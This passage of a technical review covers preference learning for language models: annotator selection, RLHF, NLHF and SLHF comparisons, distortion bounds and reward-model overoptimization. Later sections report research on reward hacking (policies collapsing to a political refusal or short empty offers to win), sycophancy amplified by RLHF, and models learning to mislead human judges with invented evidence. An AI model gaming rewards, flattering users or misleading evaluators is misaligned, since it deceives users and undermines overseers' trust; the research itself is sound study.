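Models fine-tuned on independent answers won about half of these comparisons, no better than chance, even when the answers came from 21 models. Models fine-tuned on negatively correlated answers won roughly 70% to 90%. The labels in all three datasets followed the same rule, so disagreement between annotators can't explain the failure. The independent answers differed too little in the values the judge assessed.

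Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained 44% of their choices. At least ten people compared responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree about a single prompt. They can't do this with PRISM because only one participant judged each conversation.

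Deliberately contrasting answers may differ more than the answers a deployed model would normally give. An instruction to vary values may also not produce variety in humor or level of detail, so developers still have to decide which differences they want to learn about.

### People with unusual opinions

Even when someone's judgments are in the data, a model may predict them poorly. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms that predict how individual annotators will rate a text. They used 46 English datasets on subjects such as hate speech, politeness and humor and measured how often each annotator's ratings differed from other people's ratings of the same texts.

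The algorithms made larger errors for people who disagreed more with others. With ratings scaled from 0 to 1, each additional standard deviation of disagreement was associated with a 0.025 increase in average squared error. On a 100-point scale, this would raise a typical error of 20 points to about 25. The algorithms did not do significantly better for people who had contributed more ratings.

These results are correlational, so they don't show that collecting more ratings from a person with rare views would be useless. The measure of disagreement also can't distinguish a consistent minority view from careless answers, which no algorithm could predict well. The algorithms predicted ratings of single texts rather than comparisons between texts. Still, the pattern is a reason for caution about relying on demographic weights, which don't help someone whose views are unusual in every group they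 belong to.

### The case for expert judges

Some developers prefer better judges to more representative ones. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users in a small test liked the result. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, began withdrawing it within days, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". The experts had not specifically identified flattery, but they had noticed something that the users in the test missed.

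Surge AI, a data-labeling company with a commercial interest in the question, criticizes open voting on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), arguing that voters skim and reward length, formatting and confidence. The company checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan, though the rectangular pan has almost twice the area. A careful judge is clearly better for a question like that, but when a prompt has no correct answer, the company's disagreement with a voter doesn't show that the voter was wrong.

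Expertise can also change which writing a reader prefers. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 experts, all graduates of creative writing programs, and 516 college-educated general readers to compare short passages in the style of famous authors. In each pair, one of the experts had written one passage and an AI model had written the other. No expert judged their own passage. When the models worked from instructions and examples, the reported odds imply that the experts preferred the AI passage's writing about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%. The experts also agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.41, compared with 0.08 among the general readers.

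The gap between the experts and the general readers shrank after the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works. The experts then preferred the AI passage 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which compares majority votes, reports a gap of 38.7 percentage points between experts and lay readers before such fine-tuning and 6.7 after. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the change in the experts' preferences partly to the disappearance of clichés, which had bothered the experts more than the general readers. A developer can't tell how much the choice of judges matters without also considering the answers they will see.

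Expert annotators often disagree with each other. Each MultiPref pair was judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts, and Jha (2026) reports in *Whose Gold?* that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. On 2,885 pairs, both experts chose the same answer and so did both crowdworkers, but the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these cases. That rate could arise even if both groups had the same standards. If all four annotators came from one population in which 80% preferred the same answer, about 11% of such pairs would have opposite winners by chance. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that split votes should be kept when the annotators are experts, too.

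The case for asking the public often rests on the idea that people know better than experts what is good for them. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that defenders of this idea must show that it holds for AI behavior, either in general or in the case at hand. The idea is more plausible for a chatbot's tone than for the long-term effects of flattery, which a user may not notice in a single conversation.

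*Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes that the public choose the objectives and experts write rules that they expect to achieve them. People could decide, for example, that a chatbot should help users make sound decisions, and psychologists could work out when reassurance leads to worse decisions. The public then doesn't have to predict the effects of particular answers, but developers still need a way to combine people's conflicting objectives.

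## Turning divided preferences into one policy

Once developers have collected people's judgments, they still have to train one policy from them. If the votes are divided, RLHF, NLHF and SLHF can return three different policies from the same votes. Pásztor and colleagues illustrate this with three types of people, whose rankings are the ones that formed a cycle earlier. Suppose the types now differ in size:

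| Share of people | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 40% | A, B, C |
| 35% | B, C, A |
| 25% | C, A, B |

A beats B in 65% of comparisons, B beats C in 75%, and C beats A in 60%, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Without a KL penalty, the trained policies give the answers with these probabilities:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, if annotators compare all pairs equally often | 0% | 100% | 0% |
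| NLHF | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| SLHF, first policy | 100% | 0% | 0% |

RLHF picks B because a reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is 0.55 for B, 0.525 for A and 0.425 for C. But 65% of people prefer A to B.

NLHF returns a mixture of answers that no single answer beats more than half the time. A wins 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 50% of its comparisons with the mixture, and B and C also win 50%. In this example, each answer's probability equals the winning margin between the other two. B gets 20% because C beats A by 20 percentage points, even though 35% of people rank B first.

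In SLHF, a second policy replies with the answer that most often beats the first policy's answer. The first policy therefore does best by choosing the answer that wins most often against its strongest rival. Suppose there are three possible answers, and against their strongest rivals, A wins 40% of comparisons (with C), B wins 35% (with A) and C wins 25% (with B). The first policy then chooses A.

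A small change in the population can change RLHF's policy much more than NLHF's. If two percentage points move from the second type to the first, RLHF switches from always giving B to always giving A, while NLHF's probabilities for the three answers only move from 50%, 20% and 30% to 50%, 16% and 34%. Munos and colleagues find the same contrast in another example and consider it an advantage of the Nash solution. RLHF can also choose any of the three answers, depending on which pair annotators leave out.

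None of the methods corrects for an unrepresentative sample of annotators. Suppose a developer recruits too many people of the first type, so that they make up 55% of the annotators, while the other two types keep their relative sizes. In the resulting data, A beats B 74% of the time and C 55% of the time. All three methods then give A every time, although 60% of the real population prefers C to A.

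### How NLHF finds the mixture

A policy that always trains to beat its latest version can go in circles. In the example, it would move from A to C, then to B, then back to A. Fictitious play, an older method from game theory, trains each new policy against a mixture of all the earlier ones. This is impractical for language models because developers would have to store and run many copies.

Munos and colleagues propose an algorithm called Nash-MD (the letters stand for mirror descent), which needs only the current policy and the reference. Each round has three steps:

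1. Blend the current policy π_t with the reference: π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ), where η is the step size and τ is the weight of the KL penalty.
2. For each answer y, calculate p(y ≻ π_mix), the probability that it beats an answer drawn from the blend.
3. Raise the probability of the answers that win more often: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp(η · p(y ≻ π_mix)).

Suppose training starts from a reference policy that gives A, B and C equally often. Against that mixture, A wins 52% of the time, B 53% and C 45%. After one step with a step size of 1, their probabilities are 33.9%, 34.4% and 31.7%. This first step favors B, as RLHF does. But as B becomes more common, A's win rate rises because A beats B, and this feedback keeps the policy from settling on a single answer.

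Munos and colleagues prove that if the step size shrinks suitably, the KL divergence between the solution and the policy after T rounds is at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)). Guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 takes about 8,000 rounds with τ = 0.1 and about 800,000 with τ = 0.01. The guarantee applies to the latest policy, so developers can discard the earlier ones. It assumes that the algorithm has exact values of p and can set the probability of every answer separately.

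For language models, the researchers use an approximation that trains the current policy against answers generated by a blend of that policy and the reference policy.

"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with the large language model PaLM 2 as the judge. The NLHF policy's win rate against an RLHF policy depended heavily on the weight of the reference in the blend. It was 59.8% with a weight of 12.5%, and 48.9% with a weight of zero, where the policy trains only against itself. A policy that trained only against the reference won 14.8% of comparisons.

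The ranking also depended on the opponent used for evaluation. The RLHF policy beat the reference 99.0% of the time and the best NLHF policy beat it 98.2% of the time, which would suggest the opposite order. Munos and colleagues say the experiment isn't meant to show that NLHF is better. The two methods learned from different models of the same preferences, one of which may have been more accurate, and the researchers did not tune each method's settings separately.

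### Maximal lotteries

Without a KL penalty, NLHF applies a voting rule from the 1960s to each prompt. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the rule to Germain Kreweras and to Peter Fishburn, who developed its theory under the name "maximal lotteries". A lottery assigns a probability to each candidate. It is maximal if a candidate drawn from it wins at least as often as it loses when voters compare it with one drawn from any other lottery.

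If one candidate beats every other by majority vote (a Condorcet winner), the only maximal lottery picks that candidate every time. If the top candidates beat each other in a cycle, the lottery spreads its probability over several candidates.

Maximal lotteries are attractive because they avoid an impossibility result. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings into a collective ranking meets a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person decides everything. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) cites a result by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies Arrow's conditions when the outcome can be random. In the paper's experiment, a language model trained on cyclic preferences among three colors learned to name each color about 33% of the time.

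### How SLHF uses two policies

SLHF avoids randomness by letting the policies take turns. Pásztor and colleagues call the first policy the leader, π, and the second the follower, ω. If y is the leader's answer and y' the follower's, the objective is to

maximize over π, minimize over ω: E[p(y ≻ y' | x)] − τ_L · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ_F · KL(ω ‖ ω_ref).

Once y is fixed, the follower's task is the same as in RLHF, with the probability of beating y as the score. The solution therefore has the same form:

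ω(y' | x, y) ∝ ω_ref(y' | x, y) · exp(p(y' ≻ y | x) / τ_F).

The leader's task is also an RLHF problem, where the score is the leader's chance of beating the follower's reply. Without the penalties, there is always a solution in which neither policy randomizes.

In the experiments, one network plays both roles. As the leader, it receives only the user's prompt. As the follower, it receives the prompt, the leader's answer and an instruction to improve that answer. The preference function compares the two answers in each round, and training then updates the network in both roles. The follower's updates get more weight (five times as much in the main experiment) so that it can adapt quickly enough as the leader changes.

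The follower is also useful after training, because a user who dislikes the first answer can ask for another. In the example, its replies go through the whole cycle, from A to C to B. The table shows the share of people in the 40–35–25 population who have seen their favorite answer after one, two and three attempts.

| Method | 1 answer | 2 answers | 3 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 35% | 35% | 35% |
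| NLHF | 35% | 55% | 69% |
| SLHF | 40% | 65% | 100% |

This advantage depends on the cycle. If the preference function comes from the sample in which 55% of annotators belong to the first type, no answer beats A, so the follower's best reply to A is also A. The 60% of users with a different favorite would never see their favorite, however often they asked.

### What the SLHF experiments found

For their smaller experiments, Pásztor and colleagues built a preference function from conflicting criteria. They used HelpSteer2, whose annotators had rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers trained one reward model on each attribute, had each model vote between two answers, and set p to one answer's share of the votes. The complexity model voted for the simpler answer, and the verbosity model voted for the shorter one. When the researchers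 compared 20 answers to each prompt, the votes formed at least one cycle for 57% of prompts. Because the votes came from reward models, this result is not evidence of how often people's preferences form cycles.

They then trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters with each of RLHF, NLHF and SLHF, and used the same preference function to judge the results. The SLHF leader won 73% of comparisons with the original model and 61% with the RLHF policy, and it tied with the NLHF policy. The follower did better, winning 80%, 66% and 59% against the same three models. In 60.5% of comparisons, it beat the leader's answer that it had just read, and it improved other models' answers about as well. When the NLHF policy, which had no training as a follower, was simply told to improve its own first answers, the new versions won only 49% of comparisons with the originals.

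The follower's lead disappeared in larger models. At 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the NLHF policy beat the leader in 62% and 64% of comparisons, respectively, and was about even with the follower. The 3-billion-parameter leader was still improving when training stopped. The follower also benefits from a second attempt, which a single NLHF answer doesn't get.

To simulate a user who asks repeatedly, the researchers sampled several answers from each policy, selected the best on one attribute at a time, and compared it with the original model's best answer from the same number of attempts. As the number of answers rose from one to five, SLHF's win rate for helpfulness rose from 69% to 79%, while NLHF's stayed near 64%. RLHF's fell from 32% to 4% because its policy had collapsed to a single reply, a refusal to discuss politics. With one answer each, that policy still won 59% of comparisons on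 average across the five attributes, since a short, simple refusal scores well on verbosity and complexity.

The larger experiment, whose AlpacaEval and IFEval scores appeared earlier, started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained only on example answers. After the correction for length, that model won 8.8% of AlpacaEval comparisons and a DPO model trained from it won 33.4%, less than either SLHF policy. But without the correction, the DPO model won the most, 40.2%, compared with 34.5% for the follower and 25.6% for the leader. The DPO model was also trained on answers and feedback from stronger models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

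Most of the gap between the follower's and the leader's IFEval scores existed before training. The starting model scored 67.5% when it answered normally and 59.9% when it answered as the follower. SLHF training then raised the leader's score by about 4 points and the follower's by 2.

### How much average utility a method can lose

Win rates don't measure how much people benefit from a policy. Gölz and colleagues measure this with distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility a method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that, for some population, the method delivers half the average utility that a policy could achieve with full knowledge of people's utilities.

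In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and makes comparisons by a personal Bradley-Terry formula:

P(user prefers y to y') = σ(β · (u(y) − u(y'))).

Here β measures how reliably choices follow utilities, and has nothing to do with the KL coefficient in RLHF. If one answer is worth 1 to a user and the other 0, the user picks the better one 73% of the time when β = 1 and 99.3% of the time when β = 5. Define

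D = (β / 2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 1.08 for β = 1, 2.53 for β = 5, and close to β/2 for large β. With unlimited comparisons, the worst-case results are:

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | D | D |
| RLHF and DPO | At most D², and at least about β when β is large | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Any method with one comparison per user | At least D | At least D |

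The analysis groups RLHF and DPO together because it assumes that a policy can assign any probability to each answer. With a KL limit, their distortion is unbounded, even for a fixed β, if the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently.

Some loss is unavoidable because vote shares do not shift in proportion to the utility at stake. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population that splits 50–50 on every pair of answers. For example, with β = 5 and 100 answers, suppose a minority of 19.9% gets a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from the rest, while the majority gets 0 from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority has ten times as much at stake per person, but its votes move only about four times as far from 50%, so the two groups cancel out. The special answer has an average utility of 0.199, compared with 0.080 for each of the others. No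 method can identify it from single anonymous votes, because the data would look the same if any other answer were the special one.

Collecting more comparisons from each annotator can help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions on the structure of people's preferences, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the types of people and how common each type is.

The proof that NLHF loses no more than D is short. Its policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any policy inside the KL limit, including the one with the highest average utility, U*. Gölz and colleagues show that a policy with average utility U beats that policy with a probability of at most

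1/2 + β · (U/4 − ℓ · U*), where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2) / β.

For this to be at least 1/2, U has to be at least 4ℓ · U*, and 1/(4ℓ) is equal to D.

RLHF has no such protection, because its scores depend on comparisons with answers that the policy may almost never be able to give. Suppose β = 10 and nearly all comparisons involve an answer c. Three users in 10,000 get a utility of 1 from answer b and nothing from a or c. Everyone else gets 1 from c, 0.1 from a and nothing from b. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often (0.035% against 0.027%) because of the few users who prefer it, so it scores higher. If the reference policy splits its answers between a and b and almost never gives c, a KL limit of log 2 allows RLHF to move from half b to nearly all b. Average utility is then about 0.0003, compared with 0.1 for always giving a. NLHF would favor a, which beats b 73% of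 the time.

### Worst cases and measured cases

Populations like these are constructed to make a method fail, and a worst-case bound doesn't show how often similar cases occur. A ratio can also make a small loss look large. In the example where RLHF fails, a policy that is over 300 times worse than the best available one scores only 0.1 lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

Experiments in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* give some idea of the gap between the bound and measured losses. One used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The researchers converted each training respondent's ratings into a single comparison, which the higher-rated coffee always won. This corresponds to an infinite β, for which the theory gives no guarantee. NLHF's distortion was still only 1.28 in the worst of six overlapping groups, such as age groups and coffee experts, with each group's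 outcome measured against the best fixed mixture for that group. In a second experiment, a language model rated six answers while playing different people, and the corresponding figure was 1.36.

An untrained policy that served each coffee equally often had a worst-group distortion of 1.12. This was lower than NLHF's, because NLHF had raised the population's average at the expense of some groups. On the six answers, two of which were factually wrong, the untrained policy did worse, at 1.74. A version of NLHF that gives different groups different mixtures reached 1.08 on the coffees and 1.07 on the answers.

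The numbers are low partly because a KL limit of 0.5 kept every policy fairly close to an even mixture. The experiments also didn't include RLHF, so they don't show whether NLHF's better guarantee leads to better results in ordinary cases.

### Basic requirements that reward models can fail

Another way to judge a method is to check it against axioms, simple requirements that a good voting rule should meet. One of the weakest is unanimity, which requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. A Bradley-Terry model that can give each answer any score meets this requirement. But Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can violate it. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends the result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to neural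 networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two.

They explain the failure with an example in which the features are detail and accuracy, and everyone cares ten times as much about accuracy. Answers B and C are almost identical, but C is slightly more accurate and slightly less detailed, so everyone prefers C. Answer A is as accurate as B and much more detailed, so everyone prefers A to both. If the total size of the feature weights is limited, the best fit puts nearly all the weight on detail, because this separates A most clearly from the other two. C then scores below B, even though everyone prefers C. Real reward models may have no explicit limit, but disagreement between voters can have the same effect, because large weights produce confident predictions that are wrong for some of the votes.

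Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under further assumptions, weighted sums satisfy unanimity if the compared answers differ in every direction equally often and always by the same amount. Real datasets won't meet this condition exactly, but the result suggests choosing or reweighting pairs so that a few common differences, such as length, don't dominate the fit. Even with such data, the model can fail to reproduce a majority ranking that contains no cycles.

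Another requirement is that duplicates shouldn't change the outcome. RLHF fails it in the example of the three types. If a developer adds an exact copy of B to the candidates, A has two opponents that it beats 65% of the time, and its Borda count rises to 0.57. B's falls to 0.53, so RLHF switches from B to A. This matters in practice because language models often give several versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbors, but the developer has to choose how to measure closeness.

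Halpern and colleagues point out that the common practice of keeping only the majority's choice for each pair changes the voting rule from the Borda count to Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals an answer beats by majority. In the example, each answer beats one rival, so all three get equal scores and RLHF returns the reference policy. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) attributes to Xiao and colleagues the related result that RLHF picks the Condorcet winner, if there is one, when a single evaluator labels each comparison.

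### Objections to Nash solutions

Pásztor and colleagues object to the randomness of NLHF. If the three answers are different recommendations about a medical treatment, a patient who asks twice may get conflicting advice. The same randomness is welcome for creative requests, such as asking for a metaphor about time. SLHF's leader is consistent, but in the example, 60% of people prefer C to the answer it always gives.

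Nash solutions are also sensitive to near-duplicates. Adding an exact copy of an answer makes no difference to a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding a near-copy can change it, however close the copy is. Suppose two different answers split the population exactly in half, so any mixture of them is a solution. If someone adds a lightly edited version of the first that ties with the original but beats the second 50.1% of the time, every solution gives the second answer zero probability.

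NLHF's probabilities also don't match the population's shares. In the original example, 35% of people rank B first, but the policy outputs B only 20% of the time. If the first type grows to more than half of the population, the policy always outputs that type's favorite, so a 51% majority has the same effect as a unanimous vote. Developers therefore can't rely on NLHF to represent minorities when there is a Condorcet winner.

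Random dictatorship, which draws one person at random and gives that person's favorite answer, does match the shares. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as the main example of a rule that gives people no reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, it would return A, B and C with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. But a policy that always gave A would beat this mixture 53% of the time. Random dictatorship can also miss good compromises, since it never gives an answer that everyone ranks second.

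### The preference function as an input

NLHF and SLHF drop the assumption that one score per answer can explain people's choices, but they and the theory supporting them still take the preference function as given. For example, the distortion bound for NLHF applies to the population that made the comparisons. In the 55% sample, NLHF correctly solves the game that the data define, but most of the real population would prefer another answer to the one it returns.

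Optimizing a weak preference function accurately can also expose its flaws. Of the five reward models behind the HelpSteer2 experiments, the one for verbosity predicted 78% of held-out preferences correctly, while those for correctness, helpfulness and coherence predicted only 59% to 61%. When Pásztor and colleagues gave the leader and follower equal weight in training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the leader won 85% of comparisons with the original model, the highest leader win rate among the five weightings they tried. It won by replying to every prompt with a short, uninformative offer to help if the user gave more details. The researchers conclude that the algorithm optimized its objective effectively, although the answers were poor.

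## What training does with errors in the preference function

A reward model that is right on average can still be badly wrong about the answer it scores highest. Suppose a prompt has 100 equally good answers with a true score of 0, and the reward model's score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average out to about 0 across the 100 answers, but the highest-scoring answer will typically get about 2.5, all of it error. With 10,000 such answers, the highest score will typically be about 3.9, though the answer that gets it is no better.

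Real answers differ in quality, so picking the top scorer usually does some good. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case in which quality and error are independent, normally distributed and zero on average:

expected true score = observed score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. Under this formula, stronger selection widens the gap between the chosen answer's score and its true quality, but never makes the answer worse.

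Rare, large errors do more damage. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is terrible, with a true score of −3, but the reward model gives it a 5. The model scores every other answer correctly, and those scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring answer has an average true score of about 1.5 in random samples of 10 and about 2.0 in samples of 100. The average drops to about −0.7 in samples of 1,000, because 63% of them contain at least one terrible answer. Researchers call it overoptimization when further optimization raises the reward model's score but lowers true quality.

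### Measurements of overoptimization

Gao and colleagues needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that scores highest. They treated the large model's score as the ground truth. As optimization continued, that score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

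For best-of-n, the true score followed the curve

R = d · (a − b · d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

and a and b depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = a/(2b), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The researchers chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. The simulated annotator never wavered and always chose the answer it scored higher, so human inconsistency played no part in these curves.

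Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments as ground truth. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality. It is less clear how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but did not find an explicit law for its effect.

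Policies can also exploit general preference models. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, trained policies to summarize Reddit posts and to act as helpful assistants. One of their baselines was Nash-EMA, a version of NLHF whose opponent is a running average of earlier policies. On the assistant task, Nash-EMA's answers became 40% to 50% longer than those of two more cautious methods, and more than half of Nash-EMA's answers were lists. Answers from REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that used a reward model, became just as wordy, and nearly all of them were lists.

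Whether that counts as a failure depends on the judge. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the AI judge in these experiments, preferred Nash-EMA's assistant answers to those of every other method. The cautious methods did much better against Nash-EMA when the judging criteria included concision as well as helpfulness. No people rated the answers, so users might have liked the long lists.

Formenti and colleagues give a reason why general preference models could be easier to exploit than reward models. Suppose there are K answers and n votes on each pair, and people's preferences come from scores. A reward model can estimate an answer's score from the votes on all K − 1 of its pairs, but a model that learns each pair separately has only n votes for each estimate. The bound on the largest error is greater for the pairwise model by a factor that grows roughly as √K. For 100 answers and 95% confidence, their formulas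 give a factor of about six. This factor compares upper bounds, not measured errors, and real preference models also share information between pairs.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes it worse. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. In this report's notation, RLHF changes the probability of agreement by

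Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)],

where the covariance and the average are over the reference policy's answers. Agreement therefore increases if agreeing answers are overrepresented among those with high scores.

Suppose the reference policy agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing answers win 62% of comparisons with corrections, which is a score difference of 0.5. RLHF raises the rate of agreement to 29% with β = 1 and to 97% with β = 0.1. If the reference policy never agreed, the rate would stay at zero.

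An agreeing answer can win most of its comparisons with corrections and still have a lower score than the corrections have on average. Suppose it wins 60% of comparisons with each of nine ordinary corrections but only 1% with an excellent tenth. It wins 54% overall, but the average of its log-odds is about −0.1, so the corrections have the higher average score. One very good correction can raise the average this much even when the others are mediocre, provided that it is among the answers people compare.

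Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

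Some of the reward model's bias toward agreeing with users probably comes from the human comparisons used to train it. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues add that this effect held after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities, but their own test used finished reward models and did not trace each score back to human labels. A reward model may also favor a false answer because it cannot identify the correct one. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person may believe the mistake in the prompt, but they have not tested this.

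The sycophancy of the April 2025 GPT-4o update had several possible causes. OpenAI had combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory also made the sycophancy worse in some cases. None of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback.

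Users give thumbs-up ratings to single answers, so the episode does not directly test pairwise preferences. It does show that approval can mislead developers, first as a reward in training and then as evidence in a user trial. OpenAI published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so how much the thumbs-up reward contributed is unknown.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of answers that endorse a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.5 brings the rate of agreement back to 20%. They prove that the right penalty changes the RLHF policy as little as possible while preventing any increase in sycophancy. They have not trained a model this way. The method also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and training could favor answers that the detector misses.

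### Persuading people who cannot check

Annotators who cannot verify an answer may reward one that merely looks right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions about long passages and on programming problems. For the passages, a model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming problems, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

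| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, model of Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, model of ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. After training, their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence, including statistics. Their programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the students wrote.

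Only the first row involves a reward model trained on ordinary pairwise votes. The reward in the last row came from a program, which was chosen because students in a pilot study relied on a few simple tests. That result shows what happens when a policy optimizes a weak check, with or without pairwise comparisons.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found what they consider major bugs, including inputs cut short during training. When they corrected one of the experiments, RLHF appeared to improve correctness greatly instead of teaching the model to mislead. They also report that, in the programming task, the software cut short about 35% of prompts and limited answers to 384 tokens. The limit on answers may have encouraged the dense programs that students found hard to read. Wen and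 colleagues replied that the reward models' flaws were an intrinsic part of the experiment.

This makes the size of the effect doubtful and its cause uncertain. A reward model without access to the relevant part of a passage can score little except how convincing the argument sounds. Giving annotators more time would not fix that error, because it comes from missing context. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

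### Loss of variety

Annotators may also prefer text because it is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and argue that it is a major cause of mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving a few similar answers. They base the idea on findings in cognitive psychology and report the bias in existing preference datasets, where annotators tended to prefer the answer with the higher probability under an untuned language model, even when the answers were matched on correctness. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a perfectly estimated reward would keep this bias. Collecting more votes of the same kind therefore wouldn't remove it.

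A simple model shows how a slight bias can use up most of the variety. Suppose each answer's score includes α · log π_ref(y | x), a bonus for being probable under the reference policy. The RLHF solution then becomes

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y) / β).

For example, a reference policy might choose among three equally good metaphors with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If people's bias toward familiar metaphors has strength α = 0.5, they prefer the most familiar one to the least familiar one 61% of the time. With β = 0.1, the trained policy then gives the most familiar one 95% of the time and the least familiar one 0.4% of the time. Without the bias, it would keep the original proportions.

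The evidence is mixed on which stage of training reduces variety in models' answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) recounts Liu's finding that fine-tuning on example answers preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After alignment, 40% to 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA test produced answers that all had the same meaning. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites work by Karouzos and colleagues in which some models lost the most variety during fine-tuning on examples, before any training on comparisons. The same paper also finds that some models give more varied answers than the target data.

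Training examples can also reduce variety. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's many stories about lighthouses and people named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Chat templates, the fixed text that marks turns in a conversation, can reduce variety too. Typicality bias alone therefore can't explain the similarity between models in Infinity-Chat.

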